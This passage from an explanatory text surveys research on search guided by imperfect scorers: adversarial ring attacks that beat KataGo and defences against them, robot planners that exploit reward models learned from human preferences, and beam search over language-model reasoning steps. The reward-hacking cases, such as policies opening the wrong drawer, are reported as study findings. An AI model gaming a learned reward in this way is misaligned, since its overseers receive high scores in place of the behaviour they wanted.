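In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two alternatives. In one alternative, KataGo trained against the latest attacker, then a new attacker trained against the improved KataGo, and this was repeated for nine rounds. The table gives the win rate of an attacker trained against each program.

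| Defended program | Attacker's win rate, 4,096 visits | Attacker's win rate, 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% |

Each defence worked well against attacks it had trained on. After the developers added positions from the December attacker to the training games, that attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. The 75% in the table is for a new attacker that builds a larger ring. In the arms race, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defender, which limited the number of rounds.

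Search helped much more against some attacks than others. A separate attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. Another attacker beat the December 2023 version without any ring, by getting it to give away two stones. This attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits and also did worse when the program searched more.

The other alternative was a program that Tseng and colleagues trained with a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. A convolutional network builds up its evaluation from small neighbourhoods of the board, which might have explained the trouble with large rings, whereas a vision transformer can relate distant points directly. The new program reached roughly the level of top human players, but an attacker using rings beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. They also mention a 2024 hybrid of the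 two designs that handled ring positions better but remained vulnerable.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. When KataGo plays itself, both sides undervalue the attack on the ring, so neither tries it, and the network rarely trains on a game that would correct the error. The Atari agents had a similar gap in their experience. All three defences made attacks harder, and Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large and varied enough set of attacks might still remove the weakness. Human players can stop all the variants equally easily, usually by capturing the stones inside the ring in time.

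They did not test the larger networks that KataGo began releasing in May 2024. In an August 2026 livestream, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said that people can beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing like a fool, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His remark was not a test of a particular version.

Such rings are very rare in ordinary games, so KataGo's usual results hardly reflect the weakness. An opponent who knows about it can steer every game towards a ring. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game match against KataGo 2–1 in July 2026. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin had to fight hard in the second game even with a two-stone head start, and KataGo was limited to 20 seconds per move. A Go expert on Wang's team used the ring attack without a computer's help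 and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot on a public server, then beat it again after giving it a nine-stone head start.

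## Robot controllers that search against a reward learned from human preferences

Most of what people want from a robot, such as opening a drawer smoothly, has no clear rule for success like the rule that decides who wins at Go, and good rewards are hard to write by hand. Researchers can instead show people pairs of recorded movements, ask which is better, and train a reward model on the answers. Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, used such a model directly as the objective of a controller, which then searches for movements that the model scores highly.

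Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured how such a search affects true performance. In their main experiments, only the scores are learned. The planner predicts movements with the exact simulator, so it makes none of the transition errors that misled the Doom controller.

### Planning by weighted average

Their planner uses model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control* (Williams, Drews and Goldfain, 2017) applied to autonomous driving. At each time step, the planner does the following:

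1. A policy trained to imitate recorded behaviour, the *cloned policy*, supplies a plan for the next 20 actions.
2. The planner makes 256 copies of this plan and adds random noise to each.
3. It simulates every copy and adds up the rewards that the scorer gives to its steps.
4. It averages the 256 plans, giving more weight to those with higher scores.
5. The robot carries out the first action of the averaged plan, and the planner starts again from the new state.

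Each plan's weight is proportional to exp(score/λ), where λ is the temperature (which plays a different role from the temperature in the Doom experiment). *Control of Legged Robots using Model Predictive Optimized Path Integral* (2025) explains that a lower temperature increases the influence of the best-scoring plan. If one plan scores a point higher than another, it gets 1.4 times the other's weight at a temperature of 3, which Bakshi and Bose call gentle search. At 0.01, which they call hard search, it gets e¹⁰⁰ times the weight, so the planner in effect uses only the top plan. At an extremely high temperature, all plans count equally.

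### Training the scorer on comparisons

The scorer is a small neural network that predicts a reward for each step. Its training uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. If the predicted rewards of clip A add up to R_A and those of clip B to R_B, the chance that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + exp(R_B − R_A))

A one-point lead gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the network until these chances fit the answers, with "can't tell" treated as a target of 50%. The comparisons give information only about differences in score, so the scorer's zero point and scale are arbitrary.

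Two of the tasks involve simulated walkers, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. For each, Bakshi and Bose used 2,000 comparisons by crowd workers, whose answers matched the true ranking for 73% of pairs on HalfCheetah and 64% on Hopper. In the other main tasks, a simulated robot arm must open a drawer, slide a plate or open a window. For these, a program supplied up to 2,000 comparisons per task, with deliberate mistakes that left 86–88% correct. The two researchers also labelled 300 pairs each for the drawer and plate tasks, watching two clips side by side in random order. When they expressed a preference, it was right about 97% of the time.

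The table gives average true returns, meaning total reward under each task's official definition, with successful runs in brackets. Figures for the learned scorers are averages over 20 runs per task, and most others are averages over 10.

| Planner | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy alone | 412 | 502 | 898 (10/10) | 898 (10/10) | 1,111 (10/10) |
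| Equal weights, no search | 233 | 418 | 852 (10/10) | 852 (10/10) | 1,051 (10/10) |
| Learned scorer, gentle search | 480 | 468 | 707 (18/20) | 851 (20/20) | 950 (20/20) |
| Learned scorer, hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 (11/20) | 216 (0/20) | 436 (15/20) |
| True reward, hard search | 980 | 396 | 1,090 (10/10) | 1,090 (10/10) | 1,139 (10/10) |

Harder search with a learned scorer lowered the return in every column. The worst case was the drawer with human labels. The cloned policy opened it in all 10 runs, but hard search around that policy opened it in none of 20, and its return was 76% lower. Adding the second person's comparisons, which brought the total to 500, did not help. With the true reward as its scorer, hard search beat the cloned policy on HalfCheetah and both arm tasks, so the learned scorer caused the losses on those tasks. On Hopper, hard search earned a lower return than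 gentle search even with the true reward (396 against 575). The walker fell over before the end of most runs, and a 20-step plan cannot account for that.

Human labels sometimes produced better results than synthetic ones. On the plate task, hard search scored 1,066 with human labels and 499 with synthetic labels for the same pairs. More labels helped on the drawer task, where the return with 2,000 synthetic labels rose from 899 under gentle search to 948 under hard search. On the plate task, hard search still scored only 319 with 2,000 labels.

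On the window task, by contrast, hard search improved the return from 295 without search to between 375 and 392, regardless of the number of labels. Adding noise to a good plan usually makes it worse, and selection has to recover that loss before it can gain anything. On the window task, noise lowered the true return by only 0.33 standard deviations, and selection raised it by 0.7 to 1.0. In all the other settings, noise lowered it by 0.7 to 2.2 standard deviations, and the learned scorers recovered only part of the loss.

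Two further tests suggest that the result does not depend on the exact simulator or on the scorer's inputs. When an ensemble of learned transition models replaced the simulator, harder search still reduced the return, from 377 to 255 on HalfCheetah and from 842 to 650 on the drawer. A scorer given camera images of the drawer instead of exact positions did even worse, with hard search succeeding in 1 run of 10.

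### Why held-out accuracy gave no warning

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held out from its training. The drawer scorer with 500 synthetic labels ordered 88% of such pairs correctly. But Bakshi and Bose found a correlation of only 0.07 between its scores for the planner's own 256 proposals and the proposals' true returns. For normally distributed values, that correlation means ordering about 52% of pairs correctly, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

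The two tests differ greatly in difficulty. The held-out clips come from recordings with anything from no noise to a great deal, so many pairs contrast a competent movement with a poor one. The planner's proposals all start from the same state and vary one good plan, so a scorer that can tell the clips apart may be no use for ranking the proposals. A low correlation on the labelled data can also mislead. Hopper's scorer had a correlation of 0.08 with the true reward of single steps in those data, but 0.66 with the true returns of the planner's proposals.

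Close comparisons also explain part of the failure with human labels. The scorer trained on these labels had the highest held-out accuracy, 97%, but the person had answered "can't tell" for 55 of the 300 pairs. Bakshi and Bose retrained the scorer on pairs in their true order. Hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs when they used all 300 pairs, and did equally well when they dropped 55 at random. It never opened the drawer when they used only the 245 pairs that the person had decided. The missing information was therefore in the close pairs, though even with perfect labels for all 300, hard search was less reliable than the cloned policy.

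Recordings of the failures show two kinds of mistake. With synthetic labels, the arm moved into a corner of the workspace that did not appear in any earlier recording, and the scorer's estimate for the whole episode rose while the true return fell. To Bakshi and Bose, this looks like extremal Goodhart. With human labels, the gripper pulled about 10 cm short of the handle, and the scorer's estimate for the episode also fell. They interpret this as the optimizer's curse, repeated at every step. An error makes a plan look best, the robot takes its first action, and the apparent advantage disappears when the planner scores a new set of plans.

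A reward model's average accuracy can also hide errors on one kind of outcome. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a robot policy against Robometer, a reward model that judges video of a robot's behaviour. The policy does no planning when it acts, but training optimizes it against the learned score much as a planner optimizes its plans. The task was to open the middle drawer of a piece of simulated furniture. Robometer ranked a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above an opening of the wrong drawer only 54% of the time. The overall figure was high because most failures were feeble attempts that scored low. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer openings by 10.9.

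On a physical robot, the wrong-drawer rate rose from 8.3% before training to 24.2% after it, even though the success rate also improved. The wrong-drawer rate was 10.0% for policies trained on the simulator's true result. Luo and colleagues corrected the learned score without labels by re-rendering each recorded movement with every object the instruction did not name back in its original position, so that opening the wrong drawer earned nothing. Policies trained on this corrected score opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of the physical trials.

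Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, surveyed about 150 methods of judging robot behaviour. They found no shared benchmark for how easily a search can exploit a learned scorer, and all the accuracy figures they collected came from behaviour that had not been selected by a search to fool the scorer. When a policy is trained against one scorer, they propose measuring its improvement again with a panel of other scorers. If the gain is 10 points on the first scorer and 2 on the panel, only a fifth of it has independent support.

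### How much search an imperfect scorer can support

Bakshi and Bose derive, in four steps, a limit on the damage from a single round of selection. In their derivation, w is a plan's weight as a multiple of an equal share, so w = 1 for a plan with an equal share, w = 0 for a discarded plan, and w = 256 for the only plan chosen out of 256. The scorer's error on a plan, e, is the plan's score minus its true return, with both on the same scale.

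1. The *predicted gain* from selection is the weighted average score minus the plain average score, which equals the average of (w − 1) × score. The *true gain* is the same expression with true returns in place of scores.
2. Predicted gain minus true gain is therefore the average of (w − 1) × e.
3. Because w − 1 averages zero, subtracting the average error from every e changes nothing. An error that all the plans share does no harm.
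4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square sizes. The size of w − 1 is the *distance moved*, s, and the size of the remaining error is the *error spread*, σₑ, which is its standard deviation across the plans.

This gives

true gain ≥ predicted gain − σₑ × s

If the planner divides its weight equally among the best k of N plans, the distance moved is √(N/k − 1).

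Suppose four plans score 10, 8, 6 and 4, and the error spread is 1.9. Choosing the top plan has a predicted gain of 3 over the average score of 7. The distance moved is √3, so the guarantee is 3 − 1.9 × √3, or about −0.3, and the choice may do harm. Averaging the top two plans has a predicted gain of 2, but the distance is 1, so the guarantee is 2 − 1.9 × 1, or +0.1.

Tightening the bound requires knowing more about the errors. For example, if the scorer overrates the top plan by 3.3 and underrates the other three by 1.1 each, the error spread is 1.9, and the top plan is truly worth 6.7, less than the average of 7.

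The same calculation gives the following limits for 256 plans with normally distributed scores. The second and fourth columns are in standard deviations of the scores. The last column gives the error limit as the correlation that the scores must have with the true returns.

| Plans averaged | Predicted gain | Distance moved | Error spread must be below | Correlation must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
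| Best 1 | 2.82 | 15.97 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| Best 16 | 1.95 | 3.87 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Best 64 | 1.27 | 1.73 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Best 128 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.61 |

Choosing the single best plan thus guarantees a gain only if the scorer is almost perfect. The drawer scorer's correlation of 0.07 is far below every limit in the table. Sampling more plans makes choosing the best one riskier, because the distance grows roughly as the square root of the number of plans while the best score rises very slowly. With 1,000 plans, the error limit drops from 0.18 to 0.10.

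A different weighting rule, which raises each weight linearly with the score and sets it to zero below a cut-off, can do better. As long as no plan's weight reaches zero, the predicted gain is exactly the score spread times the distance moved, so some gain is certain whenever the error spread is smaller than the score spread. When scores and true returns are on a common scale, any positive correlation between them meets this condition. Bakshi and Bose prove that lowering the temperature until λ × s equals the error spread gives the best worst-case guarantee. If the error spread is as large as the score spread, no weighting can guarantee a gain, and the safest choice is to weight all plans equally.

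In a test at 2,042 states, using the true error spread, the rule never lost anything, and its average gain ranged from 0.05 to 0.53 standard deviations across settings. Hard search with ordinary weights had a higher average gain in ten of thirteen settings, but its loss at each setting's worst state ranged from 1.6 to 8.0 standard deviations. A robot that replans at every step has many chances to reach such a state.

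The guarantee covers only the choice among one set of plans. It does not cover the harm from the added noise, the difference between an averaged plan and the plans in the average, or anything that happens after the 20 steps. On the drawer task, bad selection accounted for much of the loss. The gains from selection over an episode totaled −373 with human labels, against +632 with the true reward. On the plate task, these gains stayed positive, and the loss came from consequences beyond the 20 steps.

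### Ensembles, calibration and new labels

In practice nobody knows the error spread. Disagreement within an ensemble is one way to estimate it, but here the estimate was up to 2.8 times too small because scorers trained on the same labels share errors.

Bakshi and Bose instead calibrate the scorer on the planner's own proposals. Someone judges which proposal is better in each of 100 pairs, and c is the share of pairs that the scorer orders the same way. If scores and true values are normally distributed, the correlation between them is sin(π(c − ½)). When the scorer agrees on 75 of the 100 pairs, the estimated correlation is 0.71, and the spread of the errors is about 0.71 times the spread of the scores. When it agrees on 50 or fewer, the planner does not search. The main tests used the simulator's true returns to rank the pairs.

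| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard search, one scorer | 262 | 356 | 504 (11/20) | 216 (0/20) | 436 (15/20) |
| Hard search, cautious ensemble | 295 | 374 | 801 (10/10) | 261 (1/10) | 406 (8/10) |
| Hard search, ensemble average with straight-line weights | 485 | 448 | 538 (6/10) | 219 (0/10) | 360 (7/10) |
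| Temperature calibrated on 100 pairs | 357 | 539 | 840 (50/50) | 852 (50/50) | 959 (50/50) |

The cautious ensemble applies pessimism by averaging the scores from five scorers and subtracting one standard deviation. It worked well on the drawer with synthetic labels, where the arm had been moving into unfamiliar places that the scorers rated differently. It hardly helped with human labels, probably because all five scorers made the same mistake.

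The calibrated temperature was the only method in the table that never failed on the arm tasks, mostly because it searched very little. With human labels it did not search at all, and on both arm tasks it scored below the cloned policy alone (898 and 1,111). It beat the cloned policy only on Hopper, and on the window task it searched too little to get the full benefit. It therefore limits the damage from a bad scorer but does not make the scorer much more useful.

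Calibration also depends on who ranks the pairs. When the person whose labels had trained the drawer scorer also ranked the 100 calibration pairs, the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other person's rankings, it opened in all 10. A scorer can share its labeller's biases, and their agreement then makes the scorer look better than it is. Both people also called about 70% of the pairs ties, so only the easier pairs counted. After a correction for ties, the drawer opened in all 10 runs with the first person's rankings too.

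The most effective remedy was to collect labels on the movements the planner produces. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) had already used active querying to learn a controller's objective from comparisons. Bakshi and Bose trained a drawer scorer on 250 synthetic labels, let the planner search with it, and collected another 250 labels on the resulting movements. With the same total of 500 labels, hard search scored 834 instead of 504, although it still failed in 2 of 10 runs. Adding the cautious ensemble raised the score to 975 with no failures, which is better than the cloned policy and about as good as using 2,000 labels on the original recordings.

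During training, the planner in *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) favors uncertain plans. It adds a bonus to plans on which its ensembles of reward, transition and value models disagree, whereas a pessimistic planner would penalize them. It tries those plans in the simulated environment and then requests comparisons of the resulting movements. Across ten tasks, the success rate averaged over training was 76.1%, against 62.6% for a version without the optimistic bonus. On the drawer-opening task, the rates were 77.7% and 43.7%.

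Trying an overrated option produces the data that correct its estimate, so the bonus makes sense only while labels keep arriving. Nabail and colleagues' agent stops planning and uses its learned policy once the labels run out. Bakshi and Bose tested a similar optimistic planner with a fixed scorer. On the plate task, it scored 68 and never succeeded. Its performance also collapsed without the optimism, so its stronger search was probably the main cause of the failure.

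Bakshi and Bose tested only in simulation and used small networks as scorers. Their human labels for the arm tasks come from two people and cover two tasks. Ten runs per setting are enough to show that a controller consistently fails to open a drawer, but too few to rank methods with similar scores.

### Choosing one of many sampled actions

Larger robot systems often use a simpler kind of search called *best-of-N* selection. The system samples N actions from a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It then scores each action with a learned scorer and carries out the highest-scoring one.

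*RoboMonkey* (Kwok, Agia and colleagues, 2025) scores candidate actions with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 million automatic comparisons, in which the better action was the one closer to what a human demonstrator had done. On four unfamiliar tasks with a physical arm, using this model to choose among 16 actions raised the success rate from 35% to 60%, with 40 trials for each method. An older scorer, V-GPS, lowered the rate from 35% to 30%.

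Kwok and colleagues also measured how far the chosen action was from the demonstrator's as the number of samples grew. With V-GPS, this error began to rise beyond 8 samples, but with their own scorer it was still falling at 64, where it was 21% lower than without selection. The test somewhat favours their scorer, which was trained to predict closeness to the demonstrator using comparisons from the same dataset as the test states.

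The number of labels made a similar difference in Bakshi and Bose's best-of-N test. With 500 synthetic comparisons, choosing among 16 noisy actions was clearly worse on both the drawer and plate tasks than taking one at random. With 2,000 comparisons, selection was better than random choice for every N they tried.

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) put known errors into a scorer and tested it on 60 simulated tasks with safety rules, such as keeping clear of a person's hand. The scorer simulated each candidate for five steps, either with noise in the predicted positions of objects or with an arm that responded too strongly or too weakly. Increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 75 raised the rate of safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, averaged over the three kinds of error. An accurate scorer raised it to 49.8%, so the errors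 removed about half of the possible gain.

Results on some tasks were much worse than the average. When the robot had to hand over a can of soda and the scorer's positions were noisy, success fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75. Khattar and colleagues picked out such cases after seeing the results, and each rests on ten runs, so they show that such drops can happen but not how often.

Khattar and colleagues also tested a safety filter that discards every candidate the scorer predicts will break a rule before the planner chooses. They applied it to saved decisions from 40 of the tasks, using the scorer with noisy positions. When the number of candidates increased from 5 to 75, the number of decisions in which the chosen action broke a rule rose from 95 to 161. A larger pool contains more dangerous actions that the scorer wrongly predicts are safe, and the filter cannot remove them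 because it relies on the same predictions.

Softer selection helped here too. The planner drew a candidate at random, with higher chances for higher scores, instead of always taking the top one. With 75 candidates and the best setting for each kind of error, this raised safe completion by about 4 percentage points when the error was in the arm's response and by about 1 point when it was in the positions.

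Hiratsuka, Yamamori and Morimoto (2026), in *Verify, Act, Distill*, compared taking the best of eight candidates with averaging all eight, weighted by score, as MPPI does. On a set of long simulated tasks, a partly trained policy succeeded 34.4% of the time when taking the best candidate and 44.2% when averaging, using the same scorer. For a better-trained policy, the two methods were nearly equal, at 77.0% and 78.2%.

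Whether selection helped also depended on the strength of the starting policy. Across 40 tasks, averaging 16 candidates raised the partly trained policy's success rate from 54.1% to 80.9%. For the most thoroughly trained policy, averaging eight candidates lowered success on the long tasks by 11 percentage points. As with the drawer, when a policy already does well, the scorer can improve results only slightly but can make them much worse. The same policy did gain 6.6 points from averaging when the researchers changed the scenes in ways it had not seen in training.

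*DiVeR* (2026) proposes concentrating a scorer's training on states where the sampled actions differ widely, on the grounds that the choice among them matters less when they are similar. The drawer experiment is a reason for some caution, because the comparisons the planner needed there were the ones the human labeller found too close to call.

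## Language models whose reasoning steps are chosen by a learned scorer

A language model usually solves a mathematics problem by writing out its reasoning in steps, and a planner can search over those steps. The state is the solution so far, and each action adds a step. As in Go, the planner needs no learned transition model, because adding a given step to a text always produces the same result. It does need a scorer that can judge unfinished solutions. Overrated options caused most of the harm in Doom, Go and the robot tasks, but here much of it comes from good options the search discards.

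### Beam search and its scorers

*Step-level beam search* works as follows:

1. The language model writes K different first steps.
2. A learned scorer rates them, and the program keeps the best b.
3. The model continues each of these b partial solutions in K/b different ways, which gives K candidates again.
4. The program repeats the scoring and selection until all b solutions are complete.

The number b is the *beam width*, and discarding the other candidates is called *pruning*.

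Two kinds of scorer are common. One, the *outcome value model* (OVM), estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right final answer. To train one in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) had a model solve each training problem 50 or 100 times. They labeled every partial solution 1 if the full solution ended in the right answer and 0 if it didn't.

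A *process reward model* (PRM) estimates whether the latest step is correct, so training one requires a label for each step. Human graders can supply these, but the labels in Math-Shepherd, a widely used dataset, were generated automatically. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, a program samples several completions from each step and labels the step correct if at least one reaches the right answer. A wrong step can therefore be labeled correct if the model recovers from it, and a correct but unusual step can be labeled wrong if the model is poor at continuing from it.

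Suppose a problem asks how many bread rolls there are in 25 crates of 48. The search generates four first steps and keeps two.

| First step | Assessment | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 crates hold 860 rolls | Wrong (960) | 0.74 |
| 25 × 40 = 1,000 and 25 × 8 = 220 | Wrong (25 × 8 = 200) | 0.70 |
| 100 crates would hold 4,800 rolls | Correct | 0.45 |
| 25 + 48 = 73 | Irrelevant | 0.05 |

The third candidate step is a neat way to begin, since 25 crates hold a quarter of the 4,800 rolls, or 1,200. But few solutions in the scorer's training data start with crates that the problem doesn't mention, so the scorer gives this step a low score, and the program keeps the first two instead. Unless the model detects its mistake, the search ends with the answers 1,100 and 1,220.

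This underestimate is harmful because beam search permanently discards the step, along with every solution that would have followed from it, whereas Monte Carlo tree search eventually returns to a neglected move. Sampling whole solutions independently avoids this pruning. If the model starts with the third step in one attempt out of four and always finishes correctly from there, eight independent attempts include a correct solution 90% of the time.

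The risk also compounds, like the errors in a long simulated rollout. If each selection has a 5% chance of discarding every valid partial solution, there is only a 21% chance that any valid one survives thirty selections.

### An early advantage that disappears

Yu and colleagues compared beam search with repeated sampling, which draws several complete solutions from the model. They used two language models with 7 billion parameters each, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, and two benchmarks, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). They measured *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct.

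With one finished solution, search was clearly better than repeated sampling. On GSM8K, PRM-guided search began more than 20 percentage points ahead, but it was behind at 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook OVM-guided search at 4 solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. Both methods solved more problems as the number of solutions grew, but repeated sampling improved faster.

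The table shows how many points DeepSeekMath gained or lost on MATH with search instead of repeated sampling. Level 5 problems are the hardest. For the last row, Yu and colleagues left all Level 5 problems out of the training data.

| Problems | OVM, 1 solution | OVM, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
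| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Search therefore lost the most on hard problems, where it is supposed to help. The comparison also gave search an advantage, because it generated eight candidates for each one it kept and so produced far more text per finished solution. The PRMs may have done worse than the OVMs because of their training data, since Yu and colleagues found the Math-Shepherd labels noisy and sometimes missing.

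To find the cause, Yu and colleagues examined OVM-guided searches that kept 8 of 64 candidates at each step. They counted a partial solution as valid if at least one of several trial completions (4 on GSM8K, 16 on MATH) reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, depending on the model and benchmark, the candidates at some step included at least one valid path, but the scorer ranked every valid path too low to be kept. In the rest, the language model failed to produce a valid candidate. They did not repeat this count for PRM-guided search. Trial completions are also an imperfect test, because a completion can reach the right answer by luck after a bad step.

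As the pool of candidate first steps grew to as many as 256, more problems had a valid candidate in the pool, but the scorer's success at keeping one rose only slightly, levelled off or even fell. Failures were most common when valid candidates were rare. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, point out that a weak language model produces fewer valid candidates that might score well and more invalid ones that might get an undeserved high score. A valid path can therefore be dropped because its own score is too low or because competing paths' scores are too high, and a count of failed selections doesn't distinguish between the two causes.

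Coverage is the right measure when something else can pick out the correct solution, such as a set of tests for a computer program or an exact proof checker. When a user wants a single answer, the result also depends on which solution is chosen, and by that measure search seems to do less damage. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with its own PRM on 23 mathematics benchmarks. Choosing the best of eight complete solutions gave an average accuracy of 72.7%, compared with 71.9% for the best version of beam search and 71.2% for Monte Carlo tree search. Neither difference was statistically significant, but both searches generated considerably more text. At least one of the eight solutions was correct in 79.8% of cases, so the scorer also made mistakes when choosing among complete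 solutions.

Cinquin and colleagues found that the correlation between the process reward model's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Beam search permanently discards partial solutions based on the early, less reliable scores, while choosing among complete solutions uses only the later ones.

There is still a good theoretical case for searching step by step. If a model picks the right continuation half the time at each of 20 points, it writes a fully correct solution only once in about a million attempts, whereas a search that recognizes good continuations can find each one within a few tries. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves an advantage of this kind for a beam search that ranks partial solutions by the probability the language model gives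 them. The proof assumes that the correct path is always more probable than its rivals by a certain margin. An unusual first step like the one about 100 crates breaks this assumption. The paper also constructs a case where the assumption fails and a search that keeps only one path discards the correct one at least three times in four, however many samples it takes.

### How many candidates a noisy scorer can handle

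In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) propose a limit on the number of candidates a search should compare. They assume that exactly one of n candidates is correct, that its true quality is higher than the others' by Δ, and that every score contains random noise with standard deviation σ.

The correct candidate's score is right on average. The highest of the n − 1 wrong scores is too high by about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)), because of the optimizer's curse. The best wrong candidate therefore catches up with the correct one when this overestimate equals Δ, which happens at

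n = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

The limit is about 2.6 candidates when Δ/σ is 1, 8.4 when it is 2, and 91 when it is 3, so a modest improvement in the scorer allows a much larger pool. In the experiments, a beam of width k generates k² candidates at each step, so the largest widths within these limits are 1, 2 and 9.

They tested two scorers, a Math-Shepherd PRM and *perplexity*, on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model. It needs no extra training, and the search preferred solutions with the lowest perplexity. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

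| Language model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | PRM, width 1 | PRM, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

At width 1, the two scorers gave about the same result, as expected, because the program makes no selection. At width 4, the PRM improved all three models, while perplexity helped none of them noticeably. Llama and Mistral declined with perplexity at width 4, but the standard errors were 3.4 and 2.7 points, so chance may explain part of the decline.

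Dalal and colleagues' assumptions don't imply their claim that search should make results worse once the pool exceeds the limit. With 16 candidates, one of them correct, a random draw is right 6% of the time. The top-scoring candidate is right 26% of the time when Δ/σ is 1, 59% when it is 2, and 87% when it is 3. In the first two cases the pool is well over the limit, yet choosing by score is still far better than drawing at random. Dalal and colleagues do acknowledge that the limit is cautious and that search may keep helping beyond it.

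A real pool also tends to gain correct candidates as it grows. If each candidate has a one-in-four chance of being correct and Δ/σ is 1, the top-scored candidate is correct 45% of the time in a pool of 4 and 64% in a pool of 16. When the noise is equal across candidates, the top-scored candidate is still the best choice, so more candidates help even with a poor scorer.

Search does real harm only when the errors favour wrong steps. If the noise in the last example is three times as large for wrong candidates as for correct ones, the top-scored candidate is correct about 25% of the time in a pool of 4, no better than chance, and only about 6% in a pool of 16. The example with 99 unfamiliar plans and one familiar plan has the same problem.

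Some evidence suggests that step scorers make errors of this kind. In *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, Song, Ma and colleagues (2026) show a real selection in which a PRM gave 0.85 to a step with a calculation error and 0.76 to a correct one. They then scored both steps many times with random parts of the PRM switched off. The scores had a standard deviation of about 0.18 for the wrong step, compared with 0.03 for the correct one. This is a single chosen example, but they also found that two PRMs' scores varied more on solutions by language models unlike those that produced the PRMs' training data.

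Scorers' errors can also be systematic. *EST-PRM* (2026) reports that the scores of five public PRMs changed when solutions were altered in ways that left their correctness labels unchanged. Some PRMs were most sensitive to the position of steps, and others to an inflated number of steps. Scoring by perplexity is also biased, because predictable sentences score well whether they are true or false.

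Dalal and colleagues looked for such errors in the records of a biology test. In one case, the search dropped a path to the right answer because a path to a wrong one scored just 0.009 higher. They also report that the search's path scored higher in 25 cases where the single sample was right and the search was wrong. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a search for high scores will usually find a path that scores higher than a single sample, whether or not its answer is correct.

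They did not measure Δ or σ, so their results agree with the idea that a better scorer supports a wider search, but do not test the formula's numbers. The largest width they tried was 4, at which a single run on one subject took about a week on a graphics processor. The width at which their PRM would stop helping is therefore unknown. Their practical advice, which does not depend on the formula, is to compare widths 1 and 2 on a small set of problems with known answers before widening a search, and to check how often the top two scores are nearly tied. In the biology test, the top two scores were less than 0.1 apart in 44% of perplexity's selections.

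### Relying less on the scorer

If the scorer discards good steps, one remedy is to follow it less strictly. Yu and colleagues replaced strict ranking with random sampling that favored higher-scored candidates, and measured how often the selection kept at least one valid path. In their most extreme setting, a candidate scored 1 was only about 1.1 times as likely to be drawn as a candidate scored 0. Sampling this way still kept a valid path more often than strict ranking did, by 1.6 points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH, and 11.2 on problems from a difficulty level missing from the training data.

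An almost random choice did better than the scorer's top eight. The scorer may have favoured wrong steps, but variety probably matters too. The top eight may be near copies that all contain the same mistake, while eight random candidates are more likely to include a different idea. The test covered individual selections, so it doesn't measure how many more problems a complete search would solve.

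Yu and colleagues also tried finishing each partial solution once and scoring the completed version. Using only that score improved selection by 1.7 to 6.0 points. This improvement fits the finding that scores become more reliable towards the end of a solution, but the method requires the model to write a full solution for every candidate.

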